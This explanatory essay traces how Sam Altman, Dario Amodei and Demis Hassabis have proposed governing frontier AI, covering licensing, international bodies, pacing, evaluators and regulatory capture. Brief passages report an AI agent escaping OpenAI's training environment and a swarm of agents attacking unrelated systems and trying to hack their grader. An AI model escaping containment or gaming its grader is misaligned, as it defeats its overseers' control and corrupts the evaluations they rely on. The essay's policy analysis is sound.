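# What frontier AI lab leaders have said about who should govern advanced AI

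## The question, and Sam Altman's answers from 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them are called frontier labs, and they include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The heads of these companies often talk about who should set the rules for their products. Legislators listen, partly because the labs know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. The executives also stand to gain or lose a great deal from the rules. People often suspect them of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage, for instance by loading costs onto smaller rivals.

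The three obvious candidates to govern advanced AI are states, companies and researchers. States can pass laws and punish violations, alone or through international bodies. Companies can bind themselves and each other. Researchers are often the best judges of a model's dangers, but they have only as much authority as a state or a company gives them. Most proposals mix the three, so it is more useful to ask who should have the power to write safety standards, test models against them, block releases or slow development. The last two are stronger powers, and slowing development is the strongest because it applies before there is a model to release. An executive who calls for "oversight" may mean only the writing of standards.

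Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has at various times proposed giving each of these powers to bodies outside his company. His proposals have differed on which body should hold them and how soon.

### Licences and inspectors: May 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Altman appeared before a US Senate judiciary subcommittee. In his written text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he said only that the government "should consider" some combination of licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with incentives for companies to comply fully. Licensing is much stronger than registration, because the state can refuse or withdraw a licence, while a register only lets it know that a model exists. Altman also wanted internal and external testing before release, published results, standards that a broad range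 of experts would keep up to date, and some way of applying licences worldwide.

At the hearing, Altman went further. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day", and according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman answered with a three-part plan. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, such as whether it could replicate itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the thresholds. When Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that losing a licence could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that the agency should clearly have that power. Christina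 Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, disagreed and did not want a new agency.

In a less famous exchange that matters more for what came later, Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. Altman replied that he meant it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, and not for "what these models are capable of today". He said this might take a long time. So the licence he was asking for would have applied only to products OpenAI did not yet have, and not to GPT-4, its best model at the time. For OpenAI at least, this qualifies Senator Dick Durbin's remark that it was historic for large companies to come and plead for regulation.

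Durbin also asked how any authority could reach companies outside the United States. Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. He argued that the US could set standards that other countries would have to adopt, because few companies make competitive AI chips and the US has power over the supply chain. He told Graham that this did not have to involve a world organisation, as long as the controls had global effect.

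Six days later Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published a fuller plan, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

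They first proposed coordination among the leading projects and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the labs could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. The second option would limit development itself, which Altman had not asked the Senate to do.

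The new organisation would be "something like an IAEA", with authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find those efforts. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a model is deployed, and set security levels. These powers seem to go further than those of the IAEA, which inspects under agreements that states have signed and can report violators to the UN Security Council, but cannot shut a reactor on its own authority. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might require, individual countries would follow, and the agency would come "eventually". It would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

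Their remaining requirement was the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question. The institutions depend heavily on it, because an inspector without a reliable test for danger has little to enforce.

Altman and his co-authors would exempt companies and open-source projects from licences and audits below a "significant" capability threshold. They judged the risks of existing models to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and feared that heavy rules for weak systems would draw attention away from strong ones. The exemption is a fair reply to the charge of regulatory capture, since the burden would fall on the leading developers and OpenAI was in the lead. But that reply depends entirely on where the threshold is set, and they gave no number.

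They also wanted people around the world to decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems democratically, but admitted they did not know how to design a mechanism for doing so.

Besides citing the expected benefits, "Governance of superintelligence" argues against a halt because it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". It argues that the rewards are enormous, the cost of building falls every year and the number of builders keeps rising, so a halt would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This argument is in some tension with the proposal for an authority that tracks computing power and energy use across the world. The best defence is that a cap on a few giant projects only requires watching the largest data centres, whereas a permanent ban would have to catch ever cheaper ones. But falling costs would eventually make the cap harder to enforce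 too.

### When the rules came close

While Altman was asking for regulation, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, a broad and binding law. In May 2023 he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he took this back within days. In June *Time* magazine reported, citing documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft. The company had argued in 2022 that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The text that the European Parliament approved that month omitted earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

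This is technically consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he exempted current models. The documents don't prove that OpenAI's lobbying caused the change, because other large companies also wanted it. But they do show how the exemption worked in practice, since OpenAI responded to an actual law by lobbying to keep its own products under the lighter rules. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, arguing that such rules should be federal.

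Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on competition with China, and his testimony there is harder to reconcile with his earlier licensing proposal. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, reported that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When Senator Ted Cruz asked what a heavy-handed European-style system of prior approval would do to America's chances, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Yet the licence he had proposed two years earlier, which a model would need before deployment, is a form of prior approval.

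In his answer to Cruz, Altman didn't distinguish between ordinary AI products and systems near AGI. His positions would be more consistent if he was rejecting approval only for ordinary products and would still have accepted it for systems near AGI. Goldman also noted a marked absence of references to AI safety, which Altman had raised dozens of times in 2023, though the senators had chosen the topic. But OpenAI had changed too. It had announced a $500 billion data centre project, nearly a fifth of its people worked in sales, and by the previous summer half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

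### Back to international bodies

By the end of 2025 OpenAI was again discussing a slowdown, at first as a question. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company urged frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles. It also suggested that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI systems got closer to recursive self-improvement, in which they do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In Delhi in February 2026, Altman again made the IAEA comparison.

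The clearest statement came on 8 June 2026 in *Built for broad benefit*, which Altman wrote with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's ability to cope could keep up. They wanted shared standards because a lab or country that slows down alone falls behind, which makes commercial and national competition hard to escape.

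In the same essay, they listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. They expected AI to be doing a significant part of the company's research by March 2028, and AI research by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. So they were asking for a way to slow AI development while building what they expected to speed it up most. Their defence was that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend, is hard research that people will need AI's help to finish in time. Whether this works depends on whether automated research speeds up safety at least as much as capability, which nobody has shown.

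A second tension concerns the concentration of power. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman wrote about whether power in the future would be held by a small group or spread widely. In June, he and Pachocki said they did not want it concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. But a body able to slow every frontier project on Earth would hold a great deal of power, and they did not explain who would control that body.

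Nine days after the essay, leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies had lunch with the heads of the AI companies in Évian-les-Bains, France. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to excerpts that OpenAI released and The Star published in *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Axios' *New global order* (2026) quotes a later remark: "No single lab should be making the decisions."

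Altman's proposal to the G7 leaders was milder than the June essay. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) describes an international forum, possibly under US leadership, that could set global standards for advanced models. Chris Lehane, who spoke for OpenAI afterwards, described a space for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards, which he hoped would help secure their continued access to frontier models. Access was a concern because the Trump administration had cut off foreign use of two Anthropic models the week before. In July, Altman argued in the *Financial Times* for a US-led forum.

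According to an OpenAI official, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. Leaders of the G20 economies created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their financial regulators, and its recommendations have no legal force. On the terms described at the summit, the forum could write standards but would have none of the other powers proposed in 2023, such as inspecting AI systems and restricting their deployment. As a group of democracies, it would also exclude China, whereas the IAEA includes rival powers. Its weaker powers and narrower membership might make it achievable sooner.

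*G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, addresses this weakness. It argues that governments should accept the offer, insist on enforcement, and give government and civil society seats at the table alongside the companies. The executives had come to Évian as "indispensable partners" rather than petitioners, and they wanted an end to oversight that differs from country to country. Brookings grants that this is a legitimate business concern. It is also a reason for governments to bargain, because a single rulebook is worth a lot of money to a company that sells everywhere, and the public could ask for enforcement in exchange.

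### Limits on superintelligence

In July, employees of the labs asked for AI to advance more slowly but had no power to require it, CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Altman publicly supported pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances so that safeguards can keep up. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and that he distinguished pacing from stopping.

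At the start of September he described the US government's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model as a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its own "critical" level for cyber capability. The review was voluntary, and OpenAI did not need the government's permission.

Later that month OpenAI called on the United States to lead a global effort on AI standards (eNCA, *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards*, 2026; Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). Altman then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). But President Trump opposed a global approach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at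 UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His opposition was an obstacle because Altman's plan for international rules had, since 2023, depended on Washington using its leverage over chips and companies.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed another approach, this time through the labs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they wrote that keeping people in control was both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. First, there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and these can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Second, a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it moves past each capability threshold.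 The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The two proposed perplexity as the measure for limits. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026) had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, so we should track progress in prediction. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures despite this disadvantage and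 thought perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

"One among several" seems right. The proposed figure describes the base model, before the further training that turns it into a useful agent, so a lab could hold the base model's perplexity steady and still make its products much more capable. Labs would also have to score their models on the same text, which none of the models had trained on. And it is unclear how perplexity could express a limit *relative to people*. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that language models already predicted the next word better than humans did, though the models were far worse than people at most other things.

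The larger gap is institutional. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. In 2026 they offered a measure for the limit but no inspectorate, although the 2023 cap on yearly growth had come with one. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Landymore (2026) joked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that if AI is moving too fast, Altman is well placed to do something about it.

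According to Constantin, an AI agent broke out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, and in September the company responded by pausing both training and testing of its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful labs don't lose ground to careless ones in this way. The pause is better evidence of its sincerity than any speech. But OpenAI made the decision alone, and Altman had told the G7 not to rely on labs deciding for themselves.

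### Far bodies and near rules

Altman's most ambitious proposals have been for international bodies that no government was about to create, while his company has resisted laws that were close to passing. Critics charge that distant international bodies are easier to support than national rules close at hand. An agency that does not exist places no burden on a company, and the need for a global solution can serve as a respectable reason to oppose a California bill or a clause in an EU law. Brockman, who co-wrote the posts of 2023 and November 2026, has also given money to a political group that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI.

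OpenAI replies that frontier AI crosses borders and that a patchwork of conflicting rules would burden developers without making anyone safer. It has supported some state laws, including New York's, as steps towards a single federal standard. That rules out the crudest version of the charge, that the company opposes every rule that might actually be enacted. But the state laws it has supported are transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents and do not let the state block a model.

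A real test of Altman's position would be a bill that could pass and would let a public agency block the release of OpenAI's next model. In 2023, he briefly described such an agency to Senator Kennedy. In 2025, he told Senator Cruz that requiring prior approval would be disastrous. In November 2026, he and Brockman wrote that no lab should pass a threshold without proof of its safeguards, but they did not say who could reject a lab's proof as inadequate.

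## Dario Amodei's case for binding rules and checks on both state and company

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, wants the kind of law that Altman used to ask for. Since June 2026 he has said the US government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and since November that it should be able to block its training too. Two years earlier, Anthropic objected to a weaker bill partly because it would have let the state act before anything had gone wrong.

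### From disclosure to compulsion

California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue them. In a public letter in July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to limit enforcement to cases where harm had occurred and to scrap a planned state agency. It preferred to make a company liable if a catastrophe happened and the company's safety plan had been careless. Legislators accepted many of the changes. In a second public letter in August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

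In June 2025, Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* against a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering. He argued that AI was moving too fast for such a blunt measure and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic also backed the transparency laws SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and later SB 315 in Illinois. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wanted governments to begin with transparency and to intervene narrowly, imposing no more burden than necessary.

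Five months later Amodei decided that transparency was not enough. He explained his earlier restraint and the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but it didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then would probably have required the wrong things. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. Under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort could go to items that hardly mattered, while some of the biggest risks were left out. Such mistakes would be harder to correct in a statute than in a company policy.

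In testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), and Anthropic did not release it widely. Amodei took the test results as proof that serious risks had arrived, first in cybersecurity, and thought biological risks might soon follow.

Amodei's case for having waited is reasonable but incomplete. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The difficulty of foreseeing effects is a reason to wait, but waiting also makes them harder to manage. He partly concedes this, since he worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

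### The aviation model and its limits

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill large numbers of people if their makers are careless. He would base regulation on the approach of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed that a model posed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

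Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published with the essay, would apply the rules to developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) computing operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which Altman left out of his 2023 licensing proposal, took about twice that much computing, which would put it above the computing threshold.

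Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and regularly bring in an independent evaluator. An agency could fine them, bar them from deploying more models until they fix the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The framework offers several ways to contain this power. The agency could act only on specific violations:

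- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for any remedy, and that it should treat equally capable models alike.

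With these limits, the plan is much weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, but under the framework a developer could release a model without first getting such approval. If lawmakers adopted the limit on the agency's discretion, officials who thought the model dangerous couldn't act unless the developer or an evaluator had reached the same conclusion. The developer would often have chosen that evaluator. Anthropic recognizes the danger that companies will seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best of them at random.

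OpenAI's own framework, published eight days earlier, gave the government no power to block a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that it called for a compulsory government evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic, by contrast, would give the government a veto, though not every release would have to wait for approval. The companies also differed on state laws. OpenAI wanted Congress to write their main requirements into federal law and then override the state laws. Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

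Internationally, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, and reject the use of AI for repression at home. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so there would be no inspectorate like the one Altman wanted in 2023. Amodei hoped the benefits would eventually draw in the whole world. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a bloc of like-minded states walling itself off from autocracies, which seems fair. But Amodei told ABC News that a pause in AI development would have to be verifiable and that every relevant player, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to agree to it. In the same interview he said he did not trust China at all.

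### Five principles and a speed limit

By September Amodei wanted to slow development itself. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

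He proposed that the labs admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the US seek coordination with China. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation. Its five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes in more detail, are these:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
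2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A qualified agency would block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

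For the fifth principle, Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that labs use for research. He prefers thresholds because a company can get past them by making its models safer. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Parekh observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. That power would apply much earlier than anything in the June framework, and it answers one objection to the framework, because a model can do damage or be stolen before release.

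Embedded evaluators are meant to check that a lab does what it promises. They would watch how it trains its models and report incidents, whereas an ordinary tester sees only a finished model. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work on site. Anthropic has already let in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, along with SecureBio and Accenture. But unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can punish the bank, METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the idea but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the labs' decisions. Apollo evaluates models itself, which gives it first-hand knowledge of the problem but also an interest in evaluators being taken seriously.

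The waiting period is meant to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, and that one builds the next, without human involvement or understanding. He does not object to labs using AI for routine research tasks, as they have for years. He proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh notes that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

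The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models would take us to the point of no return, he estimates, the waits would add 84 days in total. That generously assumes that nothing progresses during the waits, when Anthropic's older models would carry on with the research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, even 14 days without any AI help would delay progress by only about seven days, and the rule takes away only the newest model, so the actual delay would be shorter.

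The rule would matter more if AI research became much faster. If a model could build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would still allow only about 24 generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. So the principle is sound as an upper limit on speed, but Anthropic's version sets the limit very high.

Anthropic gave up more with its other voluntary steps. It moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and held back one model from full use by its own staff. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than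 100 others, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Investors don't seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

All of these steps are reversible, and Amodei has not promised the longer wait he recommends for everyone. He argues that a lab which stops alone leaves AI development to others, including authoritarian states. Häggström answers that someone on course to destroy the world should stop whatever others do. They disagree mostly about whether a careful developer can make AI safe. Amodei believes one can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for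 it.

### Neither governments nor companies

In June Amodei wrote that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He warned that a government could use it to watch every citizen, or command a drone army that would obey orders human soldiers might refuse. A company could grow powerful enough to capture the state, he wrote, citing the East India Company. His proposed limits on government include a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to the bulk purchase of Americans' data for surveillance. He would also guarantee anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's own.

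Anthropic was already fighting the US government over two of these issues. It had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

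The dispute supports Amodei's distrust of unchecked governments, but it also shows a problem with relying on companies to check them. Anthropic is unelected, and the view that a supplier should not decide what a democratic country's armed forces may lawfully do has some merit. His June proposals address this problem better than the contract did, because Congress would set the limits, which would also apply to less scrupulous suppliers.

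That same June the Trump administration cut off foreign use of two Anthropic models, so Washington could already restrict access to a model without the law Amodei was asking for. The restriction distinguished between American and foreign users, which Anthropic's framework doesn't do. Amodei wants to give a strong new blocking power to a government that his company accuses of having punished it for its opinions. Both episodes help explain why Anthropic would limit that power with courts and guarantees of equal treatment.

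Amodei's example of a check on companies is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. *Fortune* described the trust's terms, as set out in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders, including Amodei, control 50.1% of the vote through one special share, held by a company of their own. Their control lapses if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

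This arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to move faster. The trustees have no stake in the share price and could in principle appoint a board that overrules Amodei. But neither the trust nor the founders answer to the public, so by Amodei's own standard Anthropic would still need an outside regulator.

### Regulatory capture and rival money

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The accusation recurred with each new proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government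 should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted it in June, and in September Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, asked why the labs' plan benefited the frontrunners.

The rules in Anthropic's framework would apply to a start-up only once it had become very large, which doesn't fit the simple charge that Anthropic wants to bury small competitors in paperwork. Khan's criticism of OpenAI's framework is more relevant, that audits and evaluations create a barrier just where a growing company tries to enter the frontier. Anthropic's framework creates the same barrier, although it at least specifies where. The November capability thresholds would, if anything, disadvantage the leading company, which would reach each one first and have to wait while others caught up. The chip controls give more reason to suspect self-interest. Amodei defends them on security grounds, and he may well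 be right, but they also hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic.

Amodei's proposals had little chance in the Congress of 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to fare better once Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may not welcome them.

Both sides had put money into the election. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which is backed by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $125 million in 2025. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the first is one donor's gift and the second is a group's total. Brockman also gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The two groups had opposite aims, and Leading the Future's first target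 was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE.

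## Demis Hassabis's international bodies, and the views of Musk and Zuckerberg

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs it for Google, first called for global institutions. Since July 2026 he has called for an American institution, which he hopes other countries will build on.

### A panel, a laboratory and an inspectorate

In October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that oversight could begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's scientists review the published evidence on climate change, and governments approve the summaries line by line, so even governments that disagree argue from the same facts. The panel does no research of its own and does not tell governments what to do. Hassabis also hoped for an AI safety research body modeled on CERN, the European particle physics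 laboratory where countries share machines that none would build alone. He said there might one day also be an equivalent of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that Altman had invoked, to audit AI systems.

By early 2025, Hassabis had expanded the role of his proposed CERN for AI so that the world's best researchers would work there together on the last steps to AGI. An inspectorate would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. He also added a sort of technical United Nations, through which many countries would have a say in how the resulting systems were used.

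A scientific panel requires little from governments, and it is the only one of these bodies that now exists in some form. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs an international report on AI safety, and the UN created its own scientific panel in 2025. A shared laboratory for AGI would be much harder to set up, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hand over the product they are competing to sell. CERN never had this problem because the particles it studies have no commercial market.

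In June 2025 Hassabis said at a London festival that rules for AI would need international cooperation to be meaningful, and that this looked difficult given the geopolitics at the time. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said, and returned to his proposal for a CERN-like body, where philosophers, economists and social scientists would join the technologists.

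*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the newsletter of the writer Robert Wright, who pointed out that this is easy to say when nobody expects the others to agree. Hassabis practically conceded the point. He said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He wasn't alone in this position. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, the AI leaders at Davos said slowing down would probably be better for everyone.

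### A Wall Street regulator for AI

Six months later, Hassabis proposed a plan that did not depend on worldwide agreement. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026, he called for the United States to set up a Standards Body for frontier AI. He did so partly because of the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic the month before, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models, with no rules or procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

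Hassabis's template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), its main tasks are writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation, licensing professionals and settling disputes. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the industry funds it through membership fees and helps run it, but the government has final authority.

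In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had already described a "frontier AI regulatory organization" under an agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. At first, private auditors would check annually whether each lab had followed its own published safety framework, and their reports would stay confidential. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to test the models themselves from the start.

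The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. The essay would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold the majority, and that he had in mind winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep their computer systems secure and fund enough safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, and Hassabis expects this exemption to cover start-ups and universities.

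At first, labs would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days" before release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's essay sets a maximum and no minimum, so a lab could release a model the day after submitting it. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had met that standard. The initial voluntary phase is his main difference from Amodei, who wants a federal agency able to block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

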